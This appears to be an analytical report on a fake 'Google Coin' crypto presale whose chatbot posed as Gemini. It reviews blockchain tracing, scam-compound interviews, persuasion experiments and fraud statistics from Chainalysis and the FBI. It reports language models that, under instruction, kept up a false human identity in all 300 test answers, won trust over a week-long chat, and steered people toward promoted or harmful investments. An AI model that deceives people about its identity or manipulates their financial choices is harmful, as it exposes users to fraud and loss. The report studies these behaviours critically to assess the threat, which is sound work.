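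The operation may have earned more than $300, because the researchers examined only a few of the presale sites and the scammers may have used addresses that the sites did not display. DomainTools argued that nobody builds infrastructure on this scale for $300, and that there were almost certainly more victims. That is reasonable, but the scale shows only that the operator hoped to earn more. The researchers also pointed to hundreds of thousands of transactions at the addresses where their tracing ended. Those addresses probably belong to services that handle money for many customers, so most of the transactions may be unrelated to this operator.

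Fake tokens can earn much more. Tenable calculated that two rounds of the SpaceX coin scam made over $430,000 in about three weeks. Unlike Google Coin, that token existed. Buyers could see it in their wallets, but at least one version of its code prevented them from selling it. The total excludes the money the scammers initially put in to set up trading, but Tenable warned that they had probably added more later, so some of the $430,000 was probably their own.

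### How to read the numbers

A public ledger shows a wallet's current balance and the total it has ever received. Neither figure measures how much victims lost, because the balance excludes money that has since left the wallet and the total includes any money the scammer sent.

Suppose a scammer sends 1 bitcoin to a new scam wallet, takes it out and sends it in again. A victim then pays 0.1 bitcoin, and the scammer empties the wallet:

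| Figure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total received | 2.1 bitcoin |
| Balance | 0 |
| Victim's loss | 0.1 bitcoin |

The total received is 21 times the victim's loss, while the balance suggests that nobody lost anything. To work out the true loss from either figure, an investigator has to identify who sent each payment, or at least decide which senders are independent of the scammer.

Silent Push found no transactions in the iToken wallets when it first looked, which it attributed to having caught the site soon after its launch. It published no later check, so the empty wallets show only that no money had arrived by early May 2025.

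### The six Google Coin addresses

No one appears to have published a trace of the six wallet addresses in the Malwarebytes post. Finding addresses is often the first obstacle in a trace, and GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, advises reporters to look for them in police reports, court records and victims' payment receipts. The Google Coin addresses, however, have been public since February 2026.

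A trace could help show whether anyone paid, by revealing when money first arrived and how many addresses sent it. The site's fixed price would also allow a check like the one on the MegaETH payments. A transfer worth about $395 when sent could be an order for 100 coins, and one worth about $3,950 an order for 1,000. A single match would mean little, but a series of matches from unconnected senders would be good evidence of sales.

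The trail might also lead to the scammers if it reached an exchange that had checked its customer's identity. DomainTools thought its most promising leads were outside the ledger. One was a Binance account that appeared to be connected to a scam wallet. Binance might know who opened that account, but the researchers had no access to its records. Investigators can also lose the trail at a mixer, a service that pools many people's cryptocurrency and pays it out again to hide where it came from.

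Empty wallets would not prove that the Google Coin site had no victims, because the site may have shown some buyers other addresses, as DomainTools suspected the giveaway sites did. Payments would be easier to interpret, but some could have come from a different scam that used the same wallets. Even a complete list of Google Coin buyers would not show which of them had talked to the chatbot before paying.

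## Interviews and experiments comparing chatbots with human scammers

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied whether a chatbot could do a human scammer's work in romance-baiting scams, in which a scammer builds a personal relationship over weeks before steering the victim to a fake investment. They asked people who had worked in scams how they use software, and ran experiments comparing language models with humans.

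### Who does the work in a romance-baiting scam

Between 2022 and 2025 the researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors whom criminal gangs had forced to work in compounds in Southeast Asia. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found the insiders through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and the victims through a Chinese peer-support group. For safety, they took detailed notes instead of recording the interviews.

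Gressel and colleagues call the three stages of the scam Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook stage, workers message large numbers of strangers, often pretending to have the wrong number. They find out each person's job, family background and investment experience, and drop anyone who seems poor, rarely replies or keeps raising doubts.

In the Line stage, scammers use an invented persona to send the remaining targets friendly or romantic messages every day for weeks or months. One survivor had posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry, a trade the scammers chose because most men wouldn't ask much about it.

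Senior specialists take over for the Sinker stage and bring the victim to a fake investment platform. They show invented profits and often allow a small real withdrawal to build confidence, then press for larger sums. Victims who try to withdraw their money face made-up fees and frozen accounts until they run out of money or give up.

The researchers examined the staffing of a division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans sketched by trafficking victims and staffing data confirmed by personnel staff. About 87% of the staff worked on the Hook and Line stages, where they followed playbooks and often copied and pasted prepared messages. The other 13% handled the Sinker stage, management, money laundering and technical systems.

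The paper's summary applies the 87% figure to scam labour in general, but the figure comes from this single division. It also counts jobs and does not measure how well software would do them. A worker with a script still has to notice when a target is losing interest and decide what to try next.

Malwarebytes suspected a similar handover to a specialist on the Google Coin site, where the bot referred harder questions to a "manager". But the compounds use specialists because a single victim can lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. An order for 100 Google Coins cost $395, and the site itself displayed the payment address, so most sales of that size would not have justified a specialist's time.

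### What insiders said about language models

From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI in 34 of the insider interviews, and all 34 interviewees said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish rough drafts, translate messages into languages they didn't speak, and draft replies to a victim's latest messages. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

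More automated uses were less common. Fewer than 35% of the 34 described practices such as generating varied opening messages or having a model answer several victims at once. None reported a model running the entire Line stage, let alone a whole scam. Insiders said the main reason was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. They also considered the final stage too important to leave to software.

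These interviews are good evidence that language models had become ordinary tools in the compounds where the interviewees worked. They cannot show what share of scams use such models, because the researchers did not choose the interviewees at random and several may have come from the same operations.

The cost argument may not apply to a site like Google Coin. A model has to process far more text in a relationship that lasts for weeks than in a sales chat, which might take only a few exchanges. Someone running a website also has no captive workforce to use instead. A chatbot could therefore be worthwhile for a fake presale even while people remain cheaper in a scam compound.

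### The seven-day experiment

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a language model could carry out the Line stage. They told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online and that each of them would chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days. One of the two was actually a language model. Participants had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner and could exchange only text.

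The human partners came from the lead author's university. They had six hours of training and took part during their normal working hours. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, though the researchers limited the conversations to friendship.

The model was mainly Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced. The researchers built software designed to make it seem human, which broke replies into short bursts, added typing errors and delays, and kept the model offline overnight. The software also summarized each day's chat so that the model could refer back to it, and could restart the conversation after a long silence. On the fourth day the model wrote that it had a fever, which gave participants a reason to feel sorry for it.

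In a questionnaire at the end of the week, participants rated how much they agreed with statements about each partner, using a five-point scale. For example, they rated whether they could count on the partner to keep promises and whether talking to the partner had made them feel less lonely. The researchers combined the answers into an overall trust score.

The model scored higher on trust, with a p-value of 0.007. If people had trusted both partners equally, a difference at least this large would have appeared by chance about seven times in 1,000. The model's lead was clearest in emotional trust and feelings of connection. The difference in reliability was not statistically significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

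On the last day, each partner also asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. About 46% installed it when the model asked and 18% when the human asked.

Participants described the model as attentive and pleasant, and one called it a "very good listener". They sent it between 70% and 80% of all their messages. Some briefly suspected it was an AI, but nearly all accepted its explanations. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, though some participants may have had more doubts during the week than they admitted.

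### How much 22 participants can show

The percentages for the app correspond to about 10 and 4 of the 22 participants. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but give no p-value. The possible p-values can be calculated from their published figures.

Participants who installed both apps, or neither, reveal nothing about which partner was more persuasive. The comparison depends on those who installed only one. If the partners were equally persuasive, each of these people would be as likely to have chosen the human's app as the model's, like the toss of a coin. The p-value therefore depends on how many participants installed both:

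| Installed both apps | Only the model's app | Only the human's app | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

The result is statistically significant by the usual standard only if everyone who complied with the human's request also complied with the model's. That is possible, since some people are more obliging than others, but the paper does not report whether it happened.

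The two requests also differed. The model recommended a productivity app, which it had first mentioned two days earlier in a story about helping a friend. The human recommended a puzzle app and gave a different explanation. Some participants may just have found a productivity app more useful than a puzzle app.

The human partners are a larger problem for the comparison. Gressel and colleagues point out that these partners lacked the months of practice and the desperation of people working in a compound. They were university employees with little personal reason to succeed, and the researchers do not report how many there were. If only two or three people played the part, the result could depend heavily on their personalities. More participants would not solve this problem without more human partners, preferably more practiced and motivated ones.

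Ten of the 32 people who began the main study dropped out, which the researchers attributed to lack of time or interest. Those who remained may have enjoyed the conversations more than average.

Even so, the experiment shows that a language model could pass as a friendly stranger for a week and gain people's trust. It also suggests that the model did this better than briefly trained humans. The evidence that it was better at getting people to act is much weaker, and the experiment did not compare it with professional scammers.

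### From a false friend to a false assistant

The experiment differed from the Google Coin site in ways that affect which of its results apply:

| | Seven-day experiment | Google Coin |
|---|---|---|
| Role | A new friend | A company's assistant |
| Time available | A week | Perhaps a few minutes |
| Apparent identity | A human | An AI |
| Request | Install a harmless app | Send Bitcoin |

The model's greatest strength in the experiment was emotional, and it had a week to use that strength. A visitor asking about a coin probably wasn't looking for a sympathetic listener, and none of the experiment's questions about the partners concerned money, so the higher trust scores are weak evidence about Google Coin.

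Gressel and colleagues also tested whether models would maintain a false identity, which is more relevant to the fake Gemini chatbot. They gave the instructions for their fake friend to three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and asked each of them five versions of "Are you an AI?" 20 times. The models kept up the pretence of being human in all 300 answers. The researchers did not test a false brand name, but a model that denies being an AI when told to would probably also claim to be Gemini.

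An assistant may need less time than a friend to influence someone because people expect it to give advice immediately. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes an experiment in which 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with AI agents, some of which had hidden instructions to steer people towards particular options. People who talked to these agents were significantly more likely to move towards harmful choices than people who talked to a neutral one. The Google Coin bot also appeared to be helping visitors while working for the scammers. The experiment only compared AI agents with each other, so it cannot show whether a human would have been more or less persuasive.

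Gressel and colleagues ran several kinds of artificial conversations, 250 of each, through Llama Guard 3, a Meta program that checks text for harmful content. It flagged 97.6% of the tax scams and 75.6% of the online shopping scams, but it did not correctly identify any of the romance-baiting conversations, which looked like friendly chat. A pitch for a fake coin mentions money from the start, so it may be more like the scams that the program caught and might be easier to detect than romance baiting. This would help only if the company supplying the model checked the conversations.

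### Does it matter that people know it is an AI?

Unlike the fake friend, which had to hide that it was a machine, the Google Coin bot introduced itself as one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether this openness is a disadvantage. In one of its four experiments, people answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. The adviser, either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant, tried to persuade them of an answer that the researchers had assigned.

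People ended up with the assigned answer 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 65% of the time with a human adviser. These figures include questions on which the adviser agreed with them from the start. On the final question, where the adviser always disagreed, GPT-5 persuaded people of a false answer in 63% of attempts and humans did so in 33%.

The researchers did not tell participants what kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed afterwards that it was an AI. Of those who guessed correctly, 69% had still accepted its answer to the final question. Many people seem to have believed the chatbot despite recognizing it as an AI, but they were answering quiz questions, which people may reasonably expect an AI to answer well.

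Financial advice may be different. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) describes an experiment in which 285 people rated written advice. The facts, figures and recommendation stayed the same, but the advice was written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online forum. People rated the planner's style above the AI's on nine of ten measures, by small to moderate margins. When no label showed the source, they still rated the planner's style higher on eight. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), which seems to analyse the same experiment, adds that the participants were US adults considering eight financial decisions, and that the researchers varied the style and the label separately.

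This is evidence against the idea that sounding like an AI helps sell investments. A scammer might have done better with a fake financial planner. However, the label changed participants' ratings of the AI-style advice more than those of the other styles, so what a chatbot claims to be may matter a good deal. The participants only read the advice and could not ask questions as visitors to the Google Coin site could.

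Neither experiment tested a familiar brand, so how much the Gemini name helped the scammers is unknown. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of how a brand might help. People tend to assume that a system is correct when it seems knowledgeable, and to let one good quality, such as fluent writing, improve their opinion of everything else about it. Google's reputation could have the same effect. To test this, researchers would need to give some participants a chatbot called Gemini and others the same chatbot under an unknown name.

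### Persuading people of false answers

The human advisers in the GPT-5 experiment were ordinary participants with no special reward for winning. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, made the comparison fairer by paying human persuaders for success. They recruited 1,242 people, of whom 888 took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others.

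Quiz takers chose a wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% of the time when a human persuader did. Both figures exaggerate the effect of persuasion, because people who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the questions wrong. Compared with that group, Claude's false arguments reduced accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the humans' by about 8.

Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and fell by roughly one point with each further question, while the humans remained equally persuasive. Quiz takers who stayed confident in a right answer when Claude argued against it were less likely to follow Claude afterwards. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall, though it did better when arguing for wrong answers.

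It may not wear off if people have no way to discover that they were misled. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, 420 students took advice from an AI system that was right four times in a row or wrong four times in a row. It then tried to talk them out of a correct answer about which they had been 95% confident on average. The students in these four groups had a conversation with the system:

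| | Right four times | Wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Students did not learn them | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

Students who learned the correct answers became much more suspicious of the bad adviser. Those who didn't trusted it about as much as the good one, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Presale buyers, like the second group, can't check the advice they were given until the listing date, so a buyer who asks the chatbot about another purchase before then has learned nothing from the first.

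Other students in the experiment saw only a one-line message naming the supposed correct answer. It changed the minds of 17% of them, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. This suggests that talking to a chatbot is more persuasive than reading a short claim, but a scam website provides much more than one line of text.

### Asking for money

A better test of what a chatbot adds to a website would compare the chatbot with a page of sales material and put money at stake. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind came close to this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, in separate studies of finance, health and public policy.

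In the finance study, participants believed they were trying out an AI investment platform. They divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a safe fund and a risky one. Some then read cards that favoured one of the funds, while others discussed the choice with Gemini, which had secret instructions to promote one of them. Participants could then divide the money again. They also received a small bonus, $1 in the US, which they could keep or invest in their chosen strategy.

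People who talked to Gemini were significantly more likely to switch to the fund it promoted, and to invest their bonus, than people who read the cards. This was true even when the researchers told the model not to deceive anyone or invent information. Telling it to use manipulative tactics, such as false promises and false urgency, made no significant difference to either result.

This is the closest experimental evidence on whether the Google Coin chatbot could have increased sales. It suggests that a chatbot can make an investment pitch more effective than written material alone, even when people know they are dealing with an AI. But the results varied by subject. In the health study, one version of the chatbot strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. People may also be much less careful with a dollar they have just received as a bonus than with $395 of their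 own.

In one experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants chatted with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with people who had an unrelated conversation, those who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. The experiment included 2,888 people, so its result is far more reliable than the one for the phone app.

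About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another chance to donate, and neither the model nor the canvassers still had a detectable influence on the decision. A short-lived effect can be enough for a crypto scam, because the victim needs to be persuaded only until the payment goes through.

In their experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the models probably succeeded because they wrote long replies almost instantly and filled them with factual claims. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. When the researchers limited a model to the speed and message length of human debaters, it did no better than elite debaters who had received extra coaching. A fake assistant does not have to slow down to seem human, so it could use this advantage fully. The Google Coin bot seems to have made little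 use of it, since by Malwarebytes' account it kept repeating the same few points.

Not every experiment on fake investments tested a chatbot. In a simulation by the Ontario Securities Commission, described in *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, participants invested 22% more in scams whose materials the researchers had improved with AI than in conventional scams. Scammers could get this kind of benefit by using AI to write a better web page.

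By contrast, *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers at getting people to repay overdue consumer loans, possibly because people feel less embarrassed about refusing a machine. That would matter less on a site like Google Coin, which offered people a profit rather than reminding them of an obligation. The AI callers may also have been less capable than the chatbots in the other experiments. Still, the borrowers were deciding whether to make larger payments with their own money, which makes the study more realistic in that respect than experiments with small bonuses.

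Choi and colleagues also found that replacing the AI with human callers six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap in repayment. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by people. If the same applies to scams, a person who took over from a chatbot could save many of the sales it would have lost, but probably not all.

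## Estimates of how much fraud involves AI

To estimate how much fraud involves AI, Malwarebytes relied on a figure from Chainalysis, a company that analyses cryptocurrency ledgers for governments, banks and exchanges. Chainalysis said that roughly 60% of the money flowing into crypto scam wallets went to scammers who used AI tools. The FBI's data for 2025 link AI to about 4% of reported losses from internet crime. Both estimates could be accurate because they measure very different things.

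### Where the 60% comes from

Malwarebytes gave no date for the figure, which was almost nine months old by February 2026. Chainalysis published it in a blog post on 28 May 2025. The next day, Jakobson explained in *AI-Enabled Crypto Scams Explode 200% in a Year* that the figure covered money victims sent to wallets Chainalysis knew to be connected with scams. Scammers who used AI received 60% of that money, compared with a little over 20% in 2024.

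Jakobson's article describes this as a rise of almost 200% in the number of successful AI scams. But an increase from just over 20% to 60% is itself a rise of almost 200%, so Jakobson probably mistook a share of money for a count of scams.

The difference matters because a minority of scams can take most of the money. Suppose that 25 out of 100 scam operations use AI, and that each of them takes 4.5 times as much as an operation without it, a ratio Chainalysis reported later:

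- **With AI:** 25 × 4.5 = 112.5 units of money
- **Without AI:** 75 × 1 = 75 units
- **Share going to AI users:** 112.5 ÷ 187.5 = 60%

Three quarters of the operations in this example don't use AI. Malwarebytes concluded from the 60% figure that AI-powered scam infrastructure "is becoming the norm". That may be true of the share of money, but the figure doesn't show that it is true of the number of scams.

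Chainalysis counted many kinds of activity as uses of AI. Jakobson lists deepfakes (fabricated video, images or audio of real people), phishing bots, fake trading platforms, voice cloning and impersonation. The post also discussed chatbots and false customer support. Some fake trading platforms claimed to run on an AI algorithm that guaranteed high returns. A scammer can make this claim without using any AI, and it is unclear whether Chainalysis excluded these cases.

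It is also unclear how Chainalysis decided which scammers used AI. A public ledger does not show whether a person or a language model wrote the messages that led to a payment, so the company must have used other evidence. The share could change a great deal depending on how much evidence it required. Neither Jakobson nor Bishop (2025), in *AI's Role in Crypto Scams*, describes the method. Both accounts came out within a day or so of the post, and Bishop's presents Alterya, a fraud-detection product that Chainalysis sells, as a remedy.

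### The January 2026 estimates

Chainalysis published more detailed figures in January 2026. The best first-hand source for them is *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026), a statement to a US Senate committee by the company's head of cyber threat intelligence. She says scammers took at least $14 billion in cryptocurrency worldwide in 2025, and that the year's total will probably exceed $17 billion.

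Chainalysis had traced the $14 billion to scam wallets by then, while the $17 billion is a forecast of the total once it identifies more such wallets. In places, the testimony does not distinguish between the two, as in the heading "$17B stolen in 2025".

The forecast is reasonable, because the company's totals usually grow after publication. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) says that its annual estimates of all illicit activity have grown by an average of 25% since 2020 as it found more addresses. PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* reports that the company raised its scam total for 2024 from $9.9 billion to $12 billion, a 21% increase. The same increase would raise the $14 billion figure to about $17 billion. In June 2026 Chainalysis was still giving both figures, according to the cryptocurrency news site AMBCrypto.

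Burns Koven also reported that impersonation scams, the category that best fits Google Coin, grew by 1,400% in a year. That growth was from a low base, since romance-baiting scams and fake high-yield investment programmes still took more money. The testimony's main example of impersonation is a wave of text messages about unpaid road tolls, which did not require a chatbot.

### What makes a scam "AI-linked"

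The January figures compare AI-linked scams with all others. A scam counts as AI-linked if the ledger shows a connection between its wallets and a seller of AI tools. These sellers often operate in Chinese on the messaging service Telegram, where they offer face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models.

This definition is clearer than the one behind the 60% figure, but it measures purchases rather than use. It would count a scam as AI-linked if the scammer bought face-swapping software and never opened it, but not if the scammer ran a chatbot on a language model and paid for it by credit card. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy their AI tools through traditional payment channels, which a blockchain company can't see.

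The "other" scams probably include many that use AI, because an ordinary ChatGPT subscription leaves no trace in a cryptocurrency ledger. Gressel and colleagues found that scam insiders routinely used ChatGPT.

The testimony gives three comparisons:

| Measure | AI-linked scams | Other scams | Ratio | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 | Average |
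| Revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 | Median |
| Transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 | Average |

A median is the middle value when the scams are ordered by size. A few enormous scams hardly affect it, but they can greatly raise an average, which here presumably means the total divided by the number of scams.

### More payments or larger ones?

AI could increase a scam's revenue by helping it reach more people, or by making it more persuasive. It is tempting to look for an answer by dividing daily revenue by daily transfers:

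- **AI-linked scams:** $4,838 ÷ 35.1 = about $138 per transfer
- **Other scams:** $518 ÷ 3.89 = about $133 per transfer

The results are almost the same. Taken at face value, they suggest that AI-linked scams earn more because they collect about nine times as many payments, each of ordinary size. This would fit the idea that AI mainly helps scammers reach more people.

However, the calculation divides a median by an average, and the result need not resemble a real payment. An invented example with three scams shows what can go wrong:

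| | Revenue per day | Transfers per day | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam A | $100 | 1 | $100 |
| Scam B | $500 | 5 | $100 |
| Scam C | $60,000 | 24 | $2,500 |

The median daily revenue is $500 and the average number of transfers is 10, so the same division gives $50. None of the three scams has an average payment that small. The true average across all 30 transfers is $2,020.

Something similar seems to have happened with the real figures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* gives the average scam payment in 2025 as $2,764, about 20 times the result of either division. The similarity between $138 and $133 is therefore not evidence that the two groups received payments of similar size.

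Even with accurate payment sizes, an investigator couldn't tell whether a scam reached many people or persuaded a large share of them. Suppose one scam contacts 9,000 people and 1% pay, while another contacts 1,000 people and 9% pay. Each receives 90 payments, and their ledger entries could look identical. To tell them apart, the investigator would need to know how many people each scam contacted, but the ledger doesn't record people who never paid.

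Burns Koven interprets the extra transfers as a sign that AI lets scammers handle more victims at once, and the larger sums as a sign that it makes big scams more persuasive. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* goes further, combining 4.5 times the revenue with nine times the activity to conclude that the scammers were reaching more people and "converting more of them". But the revenue is a total for the whole operation and the activity is a daily rate, so combining them requires knowing how long the operations lasted. Neither figure measures the fraction of people contacted who went on to pay.

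The Google Coin site could serve many visitors without a chatbot, so any benefit from the chatbot would have come mainly from persuading more of them to buy.

### Did AI cause the higher earnings?

AI-linked scams took more money than the others in Chainalysis's data, but this does not show that AI was the reason. A large criminal organisation that can afford face-swapping software can also afford more staff, more advertising and better money laundering. It would probably earn more than a small operation even if neither used AI.

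Chainalysis may also be more likely to notice a larger scam's link to an AI seller. A scam with 35 transfers a day leaves more evidence in the ledger than one with four, and investigators have more reason to study it. Some smaller scams may have bought the same tools through wallets that nobody has connected to them.

Other figures in the testimony strengthen this doubt. Scams that used phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for imitating websites and collecting people's details, were 688 times more effective "in dollar terms" than regular scams. Those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. Buying accounts is very unlikely to multiply a scammer's income by 238. More plausibly, the scammers who buy in bulk are professional gangs rather than amateurs, and the same could be true of those who use AI, which would explain much of the 4.5-fold difference.

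There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because the comparison group includes scams that used AI without a visible purchase. Any real benefit of AI therefore raises the earnings of both groups and makes the difference between them look smaller. Nobody outside the company has the data to say which bias is larger, though the gap between professional and amateur operations could easily be very large.

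Chainalysis might be able to run a better test, though the testimony does not report one. The ledger records when a scammer first paid an AI seller, so the company could compare the change in each operation's revenue after that date with the change at similar operations that had not yet bought anything. Hiring more people in the same month could still skew the result, but the test would at least avoid comparing established gangs with beginners as if they were alike.

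Chainalysis has a commercial reason to emphasise the threat, as the testimony recommends tools such as Alterya to Congress. This does not make the figures wrong, but the company's claim that AI makes scams more effective is stronger than a comparison of this kind can support.

### What people report to the FBI

The FBI approaches the question from the victims' side. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center, known as IC3, collects reports from the public about online fraud, extortion, hacking and other crimes. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) includes the centre's first separate figures for AI:

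| 2025 | AI-related | All | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 22,364 | 1,008,597 | 2.2% |
| Losses | $893 million | $20.877 billion | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud complaints | 4,356 | 72,984 | 6.0% |
| Investment fraud losses | $632 million | $8.649 billion | 7.3% |
| Complaints mentioning cryptocurrency | 7,623 | 181,565 | 4.2% |
| Losses in those complaints | $659 million | $11.367 billion | 5.8% |

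Investment fraud made up 71% of the AI-related losses. The cryptocurrency rows overlap with the investment rows, because one complaint can concern both.

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, almost twice the average of $20,699 for all complaints. Most of the difference arises because investment fraud, which causes very large losses, accounted for 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Within investment fraud, the average loss was about $145,000 for AI-related complaints and $118,500 overall. For other crimes, it was about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 overall. These remaining differences are modest and other features of the cases could explain them, so the higher average is not strong evidence that AI makes crime more profitable.

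The table of AI-related complaints by type of crime is incomplete. Its rows add up to 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, leaving 8,868 complaints and $95 million that the FBI did not assign to any listed crime. Some of the unassigned money may belong to investment fraud, so the 71% share for investment fraud could be slightly too low.

The FBI counts a complaint as "AI related" if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", whether or not it includes evidence that the criminal used AI. Someone who lost money to a fake AI trading program could therefore be counted even if the program was only a picture on a website. The definition would exclude a person who spent a month talking to a language model without realising it, unless something else in the complaint referred to AI.

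Official statements can make the category sound more precise than it is. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reproduces an FBI announcement that says AI "accounts for" the 22,364 complaints. The category's definition supports only the weaker claim that those complaints mentioned AI.

The report also compares the $632 million in AI-related investment losses with the total of more than $8 billion, and says the gap demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. Many victims probably don't, but the gap alone cannot demonstrate this, because it would also exist if most of the scammers had not used AI.

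The complaint data cannot show whether AI-related fraud is growing either, because there are no comparable figures for earlier years.

### Losses that nobody reports

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, also collects fraud reports. Malwarebytes quoted the FTC's figure of $5.7 billion in losses to investment scams in 2024. The total for 2025 was $7.9 billion, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. That is an increase of about 39%. Investment scams again caused larger losses than any other category.

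The FTC total is close to the FBI's $8.6 billion for investment fraud, but adding the two would count some losses twice because victims can report to both agencies, and Malwarebytes advises them to. The FTC total also covers all investment scams, with or without AI, so its growth does not show that AI was responsible.

Many victims never report their losses, so the Consumer Federation of America scaled up the FBI's figures to estimate the true total. It estimated losses of $148.2 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

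Both estimates are about seven times the FBI's figures, so AI's share stays at roughly 4%. The correction would change the share only if the federation had assumed that victims of AI scams report losses at a different rate from other victims. It also can't account for people who report a scam without knowing that it involved AI. The FBI counts AI-related losses as part of its total, but beSpacific writes that AI fraud "added another" $6.3 billion, which suggests an additional loss.

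*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) shows how hard it is to get a better number from complaints. It addresses how many US residents lose money each year after seeing an online investment scam that uses deepfakes. It estimates that deepfake-enabled romance-baiting scams had about 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025, but according to the paper, nobody can tell exactly how many of the known complaints meet its definition. The 2025 estimate is 17 times the number of investment fraud complaints of all kinds that the FBI received that year.

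### How 60% and 4% can both be right

The estimates conflict partly because the organisations cover different crimes. Chainalysis looked at cryptocurrency sent to known scam wallets anywhere in the world. The FBI covers many kinds of internet crime, including frauds in which companies send bank transfers to criminals, and most of its figures concern Americans.

This explains little of the gap. When the FBI's figures are limited to complaints that mention cryptocurrency, AI's share of losses rises only from 4.3% to 5.8%, which is still about a tenth of the Chainalysis estimate.

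The definitions probably matter much more. Chainalysis classified scammers, so if it decided that a gang used AI, it could attribute all the money in the gang's wallets to an AI user, including payments from people who never encountered anything made by AI. The FBI classified each complaint by whether it mentioned AI.

Suppose a gang uses a language model to translate its messages and takes $10,000 from each of 1,000 victims. All of them complain to the FBI, but only 100 mention that they suspect AI. Under their methods, Chainalysis would count all $10 million as going to a scammer that uses AI, while the FBI would count $1 million as AI-related losses, and both figures would be correct.

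The two organisations also see different evidence. Chainalysis can see some of what scammers buy, while victims see only the messages, calls and websites scammers show them. It is hard to tell who or what wrote a well-written message. People may not recognise a language model even after chatting with it for a week, as in the trust experiment by Gressel and colleagues.

If 60% of crypto scam losses went to scammers who used AI, and complaints covering a tenth of those losses mentioned AI, the FBI's share would be 6%, very close to the actual 5.8%. Nobody has measured the real fraction, but a tenth is not improbable, so the estimates can be consistent.

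The 60% could also be too high, because it covers only wallets that Chainalysis had already identified, and large organised gangs may be both easier to identify and more likely to use AI than small-time scammers. The company's wallet data are incomplete. Americans alone reported $7.2 billion in losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud to the FBI in 2025, about half of the $14 billion that Chainalysis had traced for all crypto scams worldwide. Either Americans suffer an unusually large share of these losses, or many scam wallets are missing from the total.

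Multiplying 60% by $14 billion gives $8.4 billion, which is not a reliable estimate of what scammers using AI took in 2025. Chainalysis published the percentage in May, so it can't describe the whole year, and the January testimony does not include the share of the $14 billion that went to AI-linked scams.

The FBI's 4.3% figure probably underestimates how much reported crime involved AI, since many victims would not recognise it. The true share could still be lower, because some complaints may mention AI that the criminals only pretended to use. For crypto scams, the true share could lie almost anywhere between the two estimates. It also depends on whether minor uses, such as correcting spelling with ChatGPT, count as involving AI.

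### Chatbots are missing from the counts

None of these sources counts chatbots on scam websites. Chainalysis mentioned chatbot scams in May 2025, but published accounts include no separate figure for them. The FBI describes scammers who use AI to generate conversations but does not report how many complaints involved a chat window on a website.

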